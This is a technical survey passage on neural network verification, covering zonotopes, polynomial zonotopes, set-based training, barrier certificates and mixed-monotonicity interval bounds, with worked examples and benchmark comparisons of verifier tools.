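On the main track's full set of 3,373 cases, which includes much larger networks, NNV solved 1,991 and the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164. α,β-CROWN combines splitting with linear bounds and runs on graphics processors. The runner-up, Vibecheck, uses star sets along with several other techniques. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

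NNV now uses exact analysis as a last resort. In the competition, it first ran the network on sample inputs to look for a counterexample, then tried increasingly tight approximations, and computed exact sets only if those failed and the network was small enough. Measurements by Tumlin and colleagues support this order. On 20 ACAS Xu cases for property 3, with a limit of 15 minutes each, exact stars proved 8, found 3 violations and ran out of time on 9. Approximate stars proved 10 and also found 3 violations, in an average of 0.7 seconds per case, and left 7 undecided.

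## Zonotopes passed through the layers

The approximate star method keeps a single set per layer, but it relies on linear programs to bound the units. A zonotope makes those bounds a matter of addition. It is a star set whose coefficients have no constraints except that each lies between −1 and 1. In ℝ^n it consists of a centre c and generators g₁, …, g_q, all vectors of length n:

Z = { c + e₁g₁ + … + e_q g_q : −1 ≤ e_j ≤ 1 for every j }.

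Since the coefficients vary independently, coordinate i ranges over exactly the interval c[i] ± (|g₁[i]| + … + |g_q[i]|). This simple form cannot represent every polytope. A zonotope is always symmetric about its centre, so a triangle, for example, is not a zonotope.

### Why control engineers chose them

Zonotopes came to neural networks from control theory, where the usual reference is a 2005 paper by Antoine Girard on uncertain linear systems. Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner (2026), in *RAZeR*, describe the basic loop for a nonlinear system x_k = f(x_{k−1}). At each step the program replaces f by a linear map M that approximates it near the current set, bounds the error of this replacement by a set E, and computes

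X_k = M X_{k−1} ⊕ E.

The symbol ⊕ stands for the Minkowski sum, the set of all points made by adding a point from one set to a point from the other. Applying a matrix M and taking a Minkowski sum are both exact and simple for zonotopes. To apply M, the program multiplies the centre and every generator by M. To add another zonotope, it adds the centres and joins the two lists of generators. When a square is rotated, a zonotope still represents it exactly because the generators rotate with it, while an axis-aligned box around the rotated square is too wide.

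The same loop works for a network layer. M is the weight matrix W(k), the bias shifts the centre, and the activation function introduces the error E. As with star sets, a change in layer width affects only the length of the stored vectors. The coefficients stay the same and link every neuron to the inputs.

### The ReLU step

Suppose the input z of a ReLU ranges from l to u. If l ≥ 0 the unit passes z through, and if u ≤ 0 it outputs zero, so a zonotope can represent both cases exactly. If l < 0 < u, the graph of ReLU has a bend inside the range, and the method has to approximate it. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, use a line with slope

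λ = u/(u − l),

the slope of the segment from (l, 0) to (u, u). The difference relu(z) − λz equals −ul/(u − l) at both ends of the range and falls to 0 at z = 0. It therefore always lies between these two values. If μ is half of the larger one, μ = −ul/(2(u − l)), then the output h satisfies

h = λz + μ + μe for some e in [−1, 1].

The new coefficient e adds one generator, which is zero in every coordinate except this unit's. The pairs (z, h) form a parallelogram around the graph of ReLU. Singh and colleagues chose the slope λ = u/(u − l) to minimize the parallelogram's area. Below this slope, the area is (1 − λ)u(u − l), which shrinks as λ grows. Above it, the area is −λl(u − l), which grows with λ.

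In the example network, x₁ = 1.5 + 0.5e₁ and x₂ = 1.5 + 0.5e₂. Only the middle unit needs an approximation. Its input is 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂, with l = −1 and u = 1, so λ = 1/2 and μ = 1/4. The hidden state is

- first unit: 3 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂
- middle unit: 0.25 + 0.25e₁ − 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃
- third unit: 1.5 + 0.5e₂

and the output is y = 1.75 + 0.75e₁ − 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃, which lies in [0.5, 3]. Interval bound propagation gave [0, 4], and the true range is [1, 3]. The improvement comes from the shared coefficients. The first and third units both contain 0.5e₂, which cancels when the last layer subtracts one from the other. The result also proves that y is at least 0.5, for which interval bound propagation had to split the input.

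The remaining error arises at the input (1, 2), where z = −1 and the parallelogram allows h = −0.5. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, and the approximate star method gives [1, 3] because its triangle excludes negative values. For the middle unit alone, the zonotope's range of [−0.5, 1] is wider than the box's [0, 1].

The slope with the smallest area is not always best for the output either. With slope 0, the middle unit becomes 0.5 + 0.5e₃ and the output becomes 2 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₃, which has exactly the true range [1, 3]. The area criterion is applied to each unit separately, without accounting for how later layers use that unit. Singh and colleagues considered minimizing the volume of the whole zonotope instead, but found that this required too much computation.

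The same method of choosing a slope and then bounding the error works for smooth activations. For the sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent, Singh and colleagues use the smaller of the function's slopes at the two ends of the input range. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, use the slope of the line between the end points and prove that the resulting area is never larger. For the hyperbolic tangent on [−1, 1], this reduces the height of the error band from 0.68 to 0.16.

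Singh and colleagues built the method into a verifier, DeepZ, which also accounts for rounding errors. They tested it on the first 100 test images of each dataset. For each image, the property to prove was that the classification stays correct when every pixel may change by up to ε. On a network with 88,500 hidden units that classifies handwritten digits, DeepZ proved 97 percent of the properties at ε = 0.1, in an average of 133 seconds per image. Exact stars had timed out on a digit network with 250 neurons. However, the larger network had been trained to be easy to certify, and precision fell quickly as ε grew. On a network with 34,688 hidden units, trained in the same way, DeepZ proved 97 percent of the properties at ε = 0.1, 79 percent at 0.2 and 37 percent at 0.3.

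### Too many generators

Running time also increased with ε, because a larger input set leaves more ReLUs whose inputs can be positive or negative, and each of these adds a generator. The number of generators, q, is at most the number of inputs plus the number of neurons passed so far. The ACAS Xu networks have 5 inputs and 300 ReLUs, so a set of outputs with only five coordinates can have up to 305 generators. Koller and colleagues show that the amount of computation in a pass through the network is proportional to n_max² q κ, where n_max is the greatest width and κ the number of layers. In *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026) avoid the factor q with an architecture that needs only two ordinary evaluations.

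Control engineers face the same growth, since every Minkowski sum adds generators. They measure it by the order of the zonotope, q/n, and reduce the order when it exceeds a limit. In a physical system n is fixed, so the order rises only when q does. In a network the order also rises when a layer is narrower than the one before it. With 305 generators, the order is about 6 in the last hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network and 61 at the output, although the last affine map adds no generators. A limit that suits one layer may therefore be far too strict for the next.

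*Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* (2019) points out that a reduced zonotope must contain the original for a safety proof to remain valid. Girard's method keeps some generators and encloses the rest in a box, which needs at most one generator along each of the n axes. A method by Scott and colleagues selects n generators that form a basis, expresses the surplus ones in that basis, and lengthens the basis generators enough to cover them.

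Boxing can loosen the bounds on y because it lets coordinates that moved together move separately. In the example network's hidden state, the generator of e₂ is (0.5, −0.25, 0.5). The last layer has weights (1, 1, −1), so this generator changes y by at most 0.25. Boxing it raises that to 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.25. The generator of e₁ is (0.5, 0.25, 0), which changes y by at most 0.75 with or without boxing, because the weights add its two nonzero entries with the same sign. Boxing both generators gives y in [−0.5, 4], which is a looser bound than interval bound propagation gives.

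Krsmanović and colleagues use this increase as a score for boxing. For a generator g and the next linear map M, it equals ‖|M||g|‖₁ − ‖Mg‖₁, where |·| takes absolute values entry by entry and ‖·‖₁ sums the absolute values of a vector's entries. Their method computes a similar score for absorbing g into a basis and chooses the option with the lower score for each surplus generator. On eleven scenarios with nonlinear physical systems, it gave tighter sets than existing methods in almost all cases and took on average 10 percent longer than the best of them. It did worse on two groups of benchmarks, probably because its prediction of the next map was inaccurate there. In a network, the next weight matrix is known exactly, and the formula also works for a rectangular M, but Krsmanović and colleagues did not test the method on networks.

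### Polynomial zonotopes

A ReLU network can turn a convex set into a nonconvex one, but a zonotope is always convex. In *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022) allow products and powers of coefficients, such as e₁² or e₁e₂, to multiply the generators. They approximate each activation function by a parabola instead of a line. Applying a parabola to a polynomial gives another polynomial, so the set can keep its curved shape from layer to layer.

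For ReLU, one of their formulas chooses the parabola that touches the horizontal axis at l and passes through (u, u). For the middle unit of the example network, this is (z + 1)²/4. It exceeds ReLU by between 0 and 1/4, so the error term has size 1/8, half that of the straight line. The output becomes

y = 1.625 + 0.75e₁ − 0.25e₂ + 0.0625(e₁ − e₂)² + 0.125e₃,

with the range [0.75, 3]. The true range of a polynomial is hard to compute in general, though. Kochdumper and colleagues bound the terms one by one after multiplying out, which gives [0.375, 3] here. This interval is looser than the one from the ordinary zonotope, even though the set itself has a tighter range.

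Squaring also multiplies every generator by every other. With 5 inputs and 50 ReLUs per layer, two layers of parabolas can produce about 2,600 generators before reduction. For the ACAS Xu networks, Kochdumper and colleagues therefore used parabolas in the first two layers and lines in the rest, and split the input set when the result was inconclusive. On five cases they selected, the method took 0.16 to 0.43 seconds using the hardware of the neural network verification competition. It was the fastest of 14 tools on one case, and nnenum was faster on the other four.

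The method is used mainly with networks that control a physical system, where the coefficients preserve the link between the system's state and the network's command. Kochdumper and colleagues verified a unicycle model with a 500-unit controller in 3 seconds, compared with 93 seconds for the tool JuliaReach and 526 for Sherlock. An aircraft model with 12 state variables took 7 seconds, compared with 29 for JuliaReach, and Sherlock failed on it. The method failed on one benchmark that another tool, POLAR, verified in 3 seconds. The other tools' times came from earlier papers, so part of the difference may be due to hardware.

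### From unsafe outputs back to inputs

The method of Kochdumper and colleagues is part of CORA, a MATLAB toolbox for reachability analysis developed by Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich. Later work from the group relies more heavily on the shared coefficients. In *Out of the Shadows*, Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025) treat the input and output sets as two projections, or shadows, of the cube of all coefficient values. A condition on the output therefore also constrains the coefficients, and through them the input.

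Suppose we want to prove that the example network's output is always at least 0.8. The zonotope bound of 0.5 is not enough. The bound corresponds to the coefficients e₁ = −1 and e₂ = 1, which means the input (1, 2), so the algorithm first runs the network there. The result is 1, so this is not a counterexample. Next, the algorithm asks which inputs could give y ≤ 0.8. Setting e₃ to −1, its most harmful value, leaves the condition

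0.75e₁ − 0.25e₂ ≤ −0.7.

Any input that violates this condition is safe. The remaining inputs form a triangle, and the smallest box around it has x₁ in [1, 1.2] and x₂ in [1.4, 2]. In this box x₁ − x₂ is always negative, so the middle unit is off and y = x₁. The second pass gives an output range of [1, 1.2], which proves the property without splitting the input or solving a linear program.

On larger networks, the algorithm combines this refinement with splitting and uses only matrix operations, which suit graphics processors. The refinement reduced the average number of subproblems from 1,611 to 652 on ACAS Xu and from 4,402 to 1,529 on a sentence classification benchmark, where it also raised the share of solved cases from 81 to 89 percent. It does not always save time, because each iteration takes more work. On ACAS Xu, the longest run fell from 32.5 to 15.1 seconds, but the average rose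 from 0.7 to 0.8 seconds. On a benchmark with only two inputs, the refinement barely reduced the number of subproblems, and the average time nearly doubled.

*Out of the Shadows* also compares the tool with results from the 2024 competition on eight benchmarks. The tool matched the best score on four of them and solved 99.5 percent of the ACAS Xu cases. α,β-CROWN, the competition's leading tool, solved all cases on the sentence benchmark.

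### Training for small output sets

Instead of improving the verifier, one can train the network so that a single zonotope pass is enough. In set-based training, Koller and colleagues replace each training input by a box of radius ε around it and pass this box through the network as a zonotope. If the output zonotope Y has centre c and the correct answer is t, the loss is

(1 − τ) L(t, c) + (τ/ε) ‖Y‖_F.

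L is an ordinary loss function, and τ sets the balance between accuracy and robustness. The F-radius ‖Y‖_F measures the size of Y. It is the square root of the sum of all squared generator entries, divided by the number of outputs. For the example network's output, it is √(0.75² + 0.25² + 0.25²), about 0.83. Its derivative with respect to each entry is proportional to that entry, so training shortens long generators the most. The backward pass carries a gradient for the centre and each generator, and the transposed weight matrices adjust their lengths from layer to layer.

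Koller and colleagues trained a six-layer convolutional network on four image datasets. They compared their method with TRADES, which trains on adversarial examples, and with IBP and SABR, which are based on boxes. The table gives the percentage of test images that the network classified correctly, then the percentage for which a single zonotope pass proved that the classification stays correct under every permitted change to the image.

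| Dataset and ε | TRADES | IBP | SABR | Set-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.4 / 0 | 97.8 / 95.6 | 97.9 / 92.8 | 98.8 / 95.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.0 / 0 | 46.5 / 36.8 | 54.2 / 40.0 | 63.9 / 37.8 |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 91.3 / 0 | 72.3 / 46.9 | 81.8 / 12.6 | 82.7 / 39.6 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 28.1 / 0 | 9.6 / 2.9 | 13.7 / 3.7 | 16.7 / 0.02 |

Set-based training gave more accurate networks than IBP and SABR on all four datasets, but it had the highest verified percentage only on MNIST, and its verified percentage on TinyImageNet was close to zero. The comparison may understate SABR's performance, because its developers verified their networks with a slower method that splits the problem. Zonotopes explain only part of the MNIST result, because when Koller and colleagues used boxes in the same training procedure, the verified percentage fell only from 96.1 to 95.4.

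### Networks as safety certificates

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) verifies a physical system that evolves in continuous time, and uses a neural network as the proof. The network is a barrier certificate, a function B of the system's state with three properties. B is positive on all unsafe states, it is zero or negative on all initial states, and the system's motion makes it decrease wherever it equals zero. B would have to rise through zero on any trajectory from an initial state to an unsafe one, so the third property rules out such trajectories.

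Earlier tools train a candidate network on sampled states, send it to a separate verifier, and start again if the verifier finds a counterexample. Kranzlmüller and colleagues compute zonotope bounds for the three properties in every training step and penalize each violation. The bounds cover all relevant states, so a loss of zero proves that the properties hold. The third property is the hardest because the states where B equals zero change as the network learns. The program encloses these states by splitting the state space and discarding regions that cannot contain a zero, using the link between inputs and outputs from *Out of the Shadows*.

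In tests on 13 systems with two to nine state variables, set-based training produced a valid certificate from all ten random initializations for each system. On an eight-dimensional linear system, it took 1.0 second on average, while FOSSIL, a tool that alternates between training and verification, took 47.7 seconds and succeeded in 80 percent of runs. FOSSIL was faster on four of the 13 systems, including one where it took 0.1 seconds and set-based training took 19 seconds.

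The perfect success rate depends on choosing a suitable network and settings for each system. In a separate comparison, a network with a single linear layer certified a four-dimensional linear system in every run, but never certified a two-dimensional system with exponential terms. With deeper networks, the success rate on the two-dimensional system varied between 0 and 90 percent, depending on the network and the settings for enclosing the zeros.

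## Interval bounds from mixed monotonicity

Star sets and zonotopes improve on interval bound propagation by using a more flexible set than a box at each layer. Meyer's method keeps the boxes but computes them by evaluating the network at two opposite corners of the input box. It chooses the corners from the signs of the network's derivatives and widens the result where a sign is uncertain. Control engineers developed the formula for physical systems, and it applies to networks almost unchanged.

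### Monotone and mixed-monotone functions

For vectors, x ≤ x′ means that no entry of x exceeds the corresponding entry of x′. A function f is monotone if x ≤ x′ always implies f(x) ≤ f(x′). Over a box with lower corner l and upper corner u, every output of a monotone function is smallest at l and largest at u, so evaluating the function at these two corners gives the exact range of each output.

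The first hidden unit of the example network, relu(x₁ + x₂), is monotone, but the second, relu(x₁ − x₂), is not, because it can fall when x₂ rises. The second is still easy to bound, since it is smallest where x₁ is lowest and x₂ is highest, and largest where x₁ is highest and x₂ is lowest.

Mixed monotonicity covers both cases. A function f is mixed-monotone if it has a decomposition function d(a, b), which takes two vectors and satisfies three conditions:

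- d(x, x) = f(x) for every x
- d never decreases when a increases
- d never increases when b increases.

For the second hidden unit, d(a, b) = relu(a₁ − b₂) meets all three. For any x in the box, the conditions give the chain

d(l, u) ≤ d(x, u) ≤ d(x, x) = f(x) ≤ d(u, x) ≤ d(u, l),

so two evaluations of d bound f over the whole box.

A function can have many decomposition functions, and some give much tighter bounds than others. *On sufficient conditions for mixed monotonicity* (Yang, Mickelin and Ozay, 2018) gives the example of the constant function f(x) = 1. On positive numbers, both d(a, b) = 1 and d(a, b) = a/b satisfy the definition. For x in [1, 2], the first gives the exact range [1, 1] and the second gives [½, 2]. Fingerhut and colleagues avoid the search for a good d by training networks that have one built in.

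Yang and colleagues also prove that any differentiable function f from ℝ^n to ℝ^m with bounded partial derivatives is mixed-monotone. Almost every function engineers encounter is therefore mixed-monotone, and we can infer little from this property alone about how tight the bounds will be. They point out that their construction requires bounding the derivatives of f, which may be just as hard as bounding f itself.

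### Two corners and an error term

Suppose that over the box, the derivative of output i with respect to input j stays between p_ij and q_ij. Meyer's formula treats each output separately and picks two opposite corners for it, ξ for the lower bound and η for the upper bound. It sets their entries one input at a time:

- If the centre of [p_ij, q_ij] is zero or positive, treat the output as increasing in x_j. Then ξ_j = l_j, η_j = u_j and e_j = max(0, −p_ij).
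- If the centre is negative, treat the output as decreasing in x_j. Then ξ_j = u_j, η_j = l_j and e_j = max(0, q_ij).

The number e_j measures how far the derivative can go in the wrong direction. With E = e₁(u₁ − l₁) + e₂(u₂ − l₂) + …, summed over all inputs, every x in the box satisfies

f_i(ξ) − E ≤ f_i(x) ≤ f_i(η) + E.

Meyer, Coogan and Arcak give a short proof in *Sampled-data reachability analysis using sensitivity and mixed-monotonicity* (2018). If f is a function of one variable whose derivative is mostly positive but can fall to −e, then f(x) + ex never decreases, so its extremes over [l, u] are at the ends of the interval. Subtracting ex again puts each bound on f within e(u − l) of the value of f at that end. The centre of the derivative interval determines whether the function is treated as increasing or decreasing, because this choice makes e_j as small as possible. If the derivative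 lies in [−2, 1], treating the function as decreasing gives e = 1, and treating it as increasing gives e = 2.

If every sign is certain, E is zero and the bounds are exact, because ξ and η are permitted inputs. If any sign is uncertain, the bounds may not be exact. *Tight Remainder-Form Decomposition Functions* (2021) refines the construction to tighten them. Each output may need its own pair of corners, so a function with m outputs takes between 2 and 2m evaluations.

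In the 2018 paper, the function maps a system's state to its next state, so its Jacobian is n × n. A network with n_0 inputs and n_L outputs has an n_L × n_0 Jacobian. The formula doesn't require a square matrix, because it handles one output at a time and uses only the signs in that output's row. For networks, Meyer lets i run over the outputs and j over the inputs, with different limits. The theorem of Yang and colleagues already allowed n and m to differ.

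Tests on physical systems had already shown that bounding the derivatives can take most of the computing time. Meyer, Devonport and Arcak (2019) used *TIRA*, a MATLAB toolbox, to apply several interval methods to traffic models. On a three-link road network, the methods took between 0.05 and 7 seconds. The zonotope toolbox CORA had covered only 18.3 of the 30 simulated seconds after five hours, although it had to use a smoothed version of the model and better settings might have helped. On a network of 99 links, the corner method took 338 seconds, including 332 to bound the derivatives and about 5 to apply the corner formula. Later work combines the approach with network verifiers. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) uses a decomposition function for the physical system and separate linear bounds for the network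 that controls it.

### Bounding a network's derivatives

By the chain rule, the Jacobian of a network is a product of its weight matrices, with each layer's rows scaled by the slopes of that layer's activation functions. The weights are known, so only the slopes need bounds. A ReLU has slope 1 if its input is always positive, slope 0 if it is always negative, and a slope in [0, 1] if the input can have either sign. A ReLU has no derivative at zero, but the method still works because it requires only bounded slopes.

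For other activations, Meyer uses a rule that covers nearly all the functions in the literature. The rule assumes that as the unit's input increases, the activation's slope falls to its global minimum, then rises to its global maximum, and then falls again. The first or last phase may be missing. If an interval contains the point of the global minimum, the smallest slope on the interval is that minimum. Otherwise, it is the slope at one of the two ends. The largest slope is found in the same way, using the global maximum.

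The SiLU activation, defined as z/(1 + e^(−z)), first falls slightly below zero and then rises as z increases. Its slope has a minimum of about −0.10 at z = −2.3994 and a maximum of about 1.10 at z = 2.3994. The interval [−1, 1] contains neither point, so the slope there lies between its values at the endpoints, 0.07 and 0.93. The interval [−3, 1] contains the minimum, so the slope there lies in [−0.10, 0.93].

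To add a new activation, a user supplies the function, its derivative and the two points where the derivative is smallest and largest. Methods based on linear bounds need two lines that enclose the activation on any given interval. Meyer notes that the verifier VeriNet uses several hundred lines of code to find good bounds for sigmoid-shaped functions. Meyer found only two activations that don't fit the rule. The binary step has no bounded derivative, so the method cannot handle it. The slope of the Gaussian e^(−z²) follows the opposite pattern, which a small change to the rule can handle.

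In the example network with x₁ and x₂ in [1, 2], the first and third ReLUs are always on and the second has a slope s in [0, 1]. The derivative of y with respect to x₁ is 1 + s, which lies in [1, 2]. The derivative with respect to x₂ is 1 − s − 1 = −s, which lies in [−1, 0]. So y never decreases in x₁ and never increases in x₂, which puts its minimum at (1, 2) and its maximum at (2, 1). The outputs there are 1 and 3, so the true range is [1, 3]. Interval bound propagation gave [0, 4], and the zonotope with the smallest-area slope gave [0.5, 3].

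The same network is harder to bound if x₁ and x₂ range over [−1, 1]. Each of the three ReLUs can then be on or off, so their slopes s₁, s₂ and s₃ lie in [0, 1]. The derivative with respect to x₁ is s₁ + s₂, in [0, 2], and the derivative with respect to x₂ is s₁ − s₂ − s₃, in [−2, 1]. The second interval has a negative centre, so the corners to evaluate are (−1, 1) and (1, −1), where y equals −1 and 2. These happen to be the true minimum and maximum, but the derivative with respect to x₂ seems able to reach 1 and x₂ has a range of length 2, so E = 2 and the computed interval is [−3, 4].

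The error term is unnecessary here. A derivative of 1 with respect to x₂ requires the first ReLU to be on and the other two to be off. But if x₁ + x₂ is positive and x₁ − x₂ is negative, then x₂ must be positive, so the third ReLU is on. Checking the other patterns shows that the derivative with respect to x₂ is never positive. The dependency problem has moved from the outputs to the derivatives, because interval arithmetic lets the three slopes vary separately even though the same two inputs determine all of them.

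### All runs of consecutive layers

One can also apply the formula one layer at a time. For a layer with a monotone activation such as ReLU, all the signs are certain, so each step is exact over its own input box and the result matches interval bound propagation. On [−1, 1]², the hidden units lie in [0, 2], [0, 2] and [0, 1], and the output lies in [−1, 4]. The lower bound is now exact, whereas applying the formula once to the whole network gave −3.

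| Inputs | One step for the whole network | One step per layer | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ in [1, 2] | [1, 3] | [0, 4] | [1, 3] |
| x₁, x₂ in [−1, 1] | [−3, 4] | [−1, 4] | [−1, 2] |

A single step for the whole network preserves the output's dependence on the inputs, but it needs bounds on a product of many interval matrices. These bounds widen with depth, and the error term grows with them. One step per layer keeps the derivative bounds narrow but loses, at every layer, the dependence between units that share the same inputs. Intermediate steps, of two or three layers for example, preserve more of this dependence but widen the derivative bounds. The best choice depends on the weights and the input box, so Meyer's algorithm tries every partial network.

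A network with L layers has L(L + 1)/2 partial networks, one for each choice of first and last layer. The algorithm goes through the layers in order. At layer k it

1. uses the box for layer k − 1 to bound the inputs of layer k's activations, and from these their slopes
2. updates the Jacobian bounds of every partial network that ends at layer k, by multiplying the bounds of the same run up to layer k − 1 by the new layer's weights and slopes
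3. applies the corner formula to each of these k partial networks, using the box already computed for the layer before the run starts
4. intersects the k resulting boxes and passes the intersection on to layer k + 1.

The intersection is sound because each box contains every state that the layer can reach. The partial network from layer j to layer k has an n_k × n_{j−1} Jacobian, so most of these Jacobians are rectangular. The example network has three partial networks. For inputs in [1, 2]², the algorithm intersects [1, 3] with [0, 4] and returns [1, 3], which is the exact range. For inputs in [−1, 1]², it returns [−1, 4].

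Meyer concludes that the result is at least as tight as that of any fixed way of cutting the network into runs. The argument assumes that tighter derivative bounds always give tighter output bounds, but they can sometimes give looser ones by changing the choice of corners. For f(x) = x on [−1, 1], the derivative bounds [−2, 1] give the exact range [−1, 1], but the tighter bounds [−0.5, 1] give [−2, 2]. The intersection usually prevents this loosening, but not always.

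Yang and colleagues suggest dividing the input box when the signs of the derivatives are uncertain. In the example, three boxes are enough to recover the true range, [−1, 2]. Where x₂ is in [0, 1], the third ReLU is always on, the derivative with respect to x₂ is at most zero, and the corner formula gives [−1, 2]. Splitting the other half at x₁ = 0 makes one more ReLU certain in each piece, and the pieces give [0, 1] and [0, 2]. Meyer's paper provides only the bounding step and leaves the splitting to a larger verifier.

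### Meyer's comparisons

Meyer compared the algorithm with interval bound propagation and four other methods on a laptop. ReluVal, Neurify and VeriNet carry linear functions of the input forward through the network, and CROWN carries linear bounds backwards from the output. The original tools are written in several languages, so Meyer reimplemented their bounding steps in MATLAB from the published descriptions and left out the refinement that some of the tools use afterwards. The running times of these reimplementations may therefore differ greatly from those of the original tools.

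The first test used three ReLU networks that classify handwritten digits. Each has 784 inputs, ten outputs and 2, 4 or 6 hidden layers of 256 units. The input set let every pixel vary by 0.03, and Meyer ran each method on 250 images. The table gives the percentage of images on which Meyer's bounds were at least as tight as the other method's, followed by the other method's average time in seconds.

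| Compared with | 2 hidden layers | 4 hidden layers | 6 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | 100%, 0.012 s | 100%, 0.019 s | 100%, 0.025 s |
| ReluVal | 80%, 42 s | 74.8%, 62 s | 65.6%, 85 s |
| Neurify | 72.4%, 43 s | 72%, 62 s | 58.8%, 84 s |
| VeriNet | 70.4%, 0.012 s | 54%, 0.019 s | 15.6%, 0.026 s |
| CROWN | 70.4%, 0.78 s | 54%, 4.1 s | 15.6%, 10 s |

Meyer's own algorithm took 15, 36 and 69 seconds. Its bounds were 10 to 1,000 times tighter than interval bound propagation's. Compared with CROWN, it did well on the shallowest network and poorly on the deepest, as one would expect if the derivative bounds widen with every layer. It was also 7 to 19 times slower than CROWN, partly because a layer of 256 units can need 512 corner evaluations for each partial network that ends at that layer.

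The second test used a digit classifier with six hidden layers of 200 sigmoid units. ReluVal and Neurify cannot handle sigmoids, and the reimplementations of VeriNet and CROWN failed on all 250 images, even after Meyer made the input set 1,000 times smaller. Meyer attributes the failures to very loose intermediate bounds, which made e^(−z) overflow in the formula e^(−z)/(1 + e^(−z))² for the sigmoid's slope. If σ is the sigmoid's value, the slope also equals σ(1 − σ), which does not overflow. Meyer adds that the published form of CROWN cannot represent a horizontal line. The failures therefore depend partly on how the formulas were written and do not show how tight the two methods' bounds can be on sigmoid networks.

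To cover more activations and shapes, Meyer also generated random networks whose layers could differ in width. The 10,000 small networks had one to five layers, up to ten inputs and outputs, and hidden layers of up to 30 units. The 1,000 large networks had five to ten layers, 500 to 1,000 inputs, 10 to 50 outputs, and hidden layers of 100 to 200 units. Each input could vary by 0.1 around a random point. Besides ReLU, tanh and SiLU, the test included ELU, which equals e^z − 1 for negative z and z otherwise. The table gives the percentages of networks on which Meyer's bounds were at least as tight and strictly tighter, in that order.

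| Activation | Small, against interval propagation | Small, against CROWN | Large, against interval propagation | Large, against CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 100 / 73 | 43 / 12 | 100 / 0 | 0.1 / 0 |
| Tanh | 100 / 71 | 31 / 10 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 2 |
| ELU | 100 / 79 | 38 / 17 | 100 / 0 | CROWN failed |
| SiLU | 100 / 79 | not applicable | 100 / 0 | not applicable |

On the small networks, only interval bound propagation was clearly inferior to the other methods, and Meyer argues that the methods complement each other. The results on the large networks are less favorable to the new method than Meyer's summary suggests. The new method was never strictly tighter than interval bound propagation on these networks, but it took about 2,000 times as long for ReLU, at 33 milliseconds per neuron compared with 0.016. With hundreds of uncertain inputs, the error terms of the longer partial networks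 were probably so large that only the one-layer steps contributed to the intersection. Meyer highlights that the new method beat VeriNet on 79 percent of the large ELU networks. Interval bound propagation, which is much faster, must have beaten VeriNet about as often, because the new method's bounds were no better on those networks.

The 100 percent scores against interval bound propagation are expected for ReLU, tanh and ELU, because these functions never decrease and the one-layer steps reproduce its bounds. The scores are harder to explain for SiLU. For a single SiLU with an input in [−3, 1], the corner formula gives [−0.54, 1.13]. The true range is [−0.28, 0.73], which Meyer's extended version of interval bound propagation finds directly. The published algorithm can therefore give looser bounds than interval bound propagation when an activation is not monotone. Intersecting the two results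 at each layer would prevent this with little extra computation.

### Uncertain weights and biases

So far, the weights have been known and only the input uncertain. Meyer (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Uncertain Parameters*, lets every weight and bias lie anywhere in a given interval, so the output bounds hold for a whole family of networks. Meyer intends this for training a network while keeping it provably safe, and for repairing an unsafe network with the smallest possible change to its weights. The extension also makes networks more like ordinary control systems, since each step now has its own unknowns, W(k) and b(k), just as a physical system can receive an unknown disturbance at every time step. The 2018 formula for physical systems already included such uncertain parameters.

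The algorithm stays the same but has more uncertain inputs. For a partial network from layer j to layer k, these are the state x(j−1) and all the weights and biases of layers j to k. The Jacobian has a column for each. The derivative of a layer's weighted sum with respect to one of its weights is the activation that the weight multiplies, and the derivative with respect to the bias is 1. The chain rule propagates both through the later layers. The whole example network has 2 inputs, 9 weights and 4 biases, so its Jacobian has one row and 15 columns.

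For instance, let the output weight of the second hidden unit be a number c in [0.9, 1.1] instead of 1, with x₁ and x₂ in [1, 2]. Then y = x₁ + c·relu(x₁ − x₂). The derivative with respect to c is the value of the second hidden unit, which is never negative. The derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₂ have the same signs as before. The low corner, x = (1, 2) with c = 0.9, gives y = 1, and the high corner, x = (2, 1) with c = 1.1, gives y = 3.1. The exact range over the inputs and the uncertain weight is therefore [1, 3.1].

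Meyer knew of no comparable method, so he built one by extending error-based symbolic interval propagation (ESIP), the technique behind VeriNet. For each neuron, ESIP stores a linear function of the inputs, together with a matrix of possible errors. When the weights are uncertain, this function contains products of weights and inputs, which grow longer with each layer. Meyer ran both methods on ten random ReLU networks for each depth, with 20 units in every layer and random intervals within [−1, 1] for all inputs, weights and biases. Width here means the length of the vector of interval widths at the output.

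| Layers | Width, mixed monotonicity | Width, ESIP | Time, mixed monotonicity | Time, ESIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.2 | 21.2 | 0.067 s | 0.79 s |
| 2 | 201 | 263 | 0.25 s | 368 s |
| 3 | 2,144 | out of memory | 0.64 s | out of memory |
| 6 | 2.9 million | not run | 4.2 s | not run |
| 10 | 44 billion | not run | 18 s | not run |

The widths grow about tenfold with each layer. Part of this growth is real, because weights in such wide intervals can amplify a signal at every layer, but the bounds are too wide to be useful for proofs. The experiment is a better test of speed and memory than of precision on realistic problems, where the weight intervals would be far narrower.

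ESIP's memory problem comes partly from how it stores its matrix. Meyer's version reserves a column for every product of a new weight with every earlier term. For three layers of 20 units, the matrix takes up 215 gigabytes. Almost all of its entries are zero, because a neuron's function contains only the products along paths that lead to that neuron, fewer than 9,000 here. A more compact format would probably have let ESIP handle three layers, although the number of products still grows exponentially with depth.

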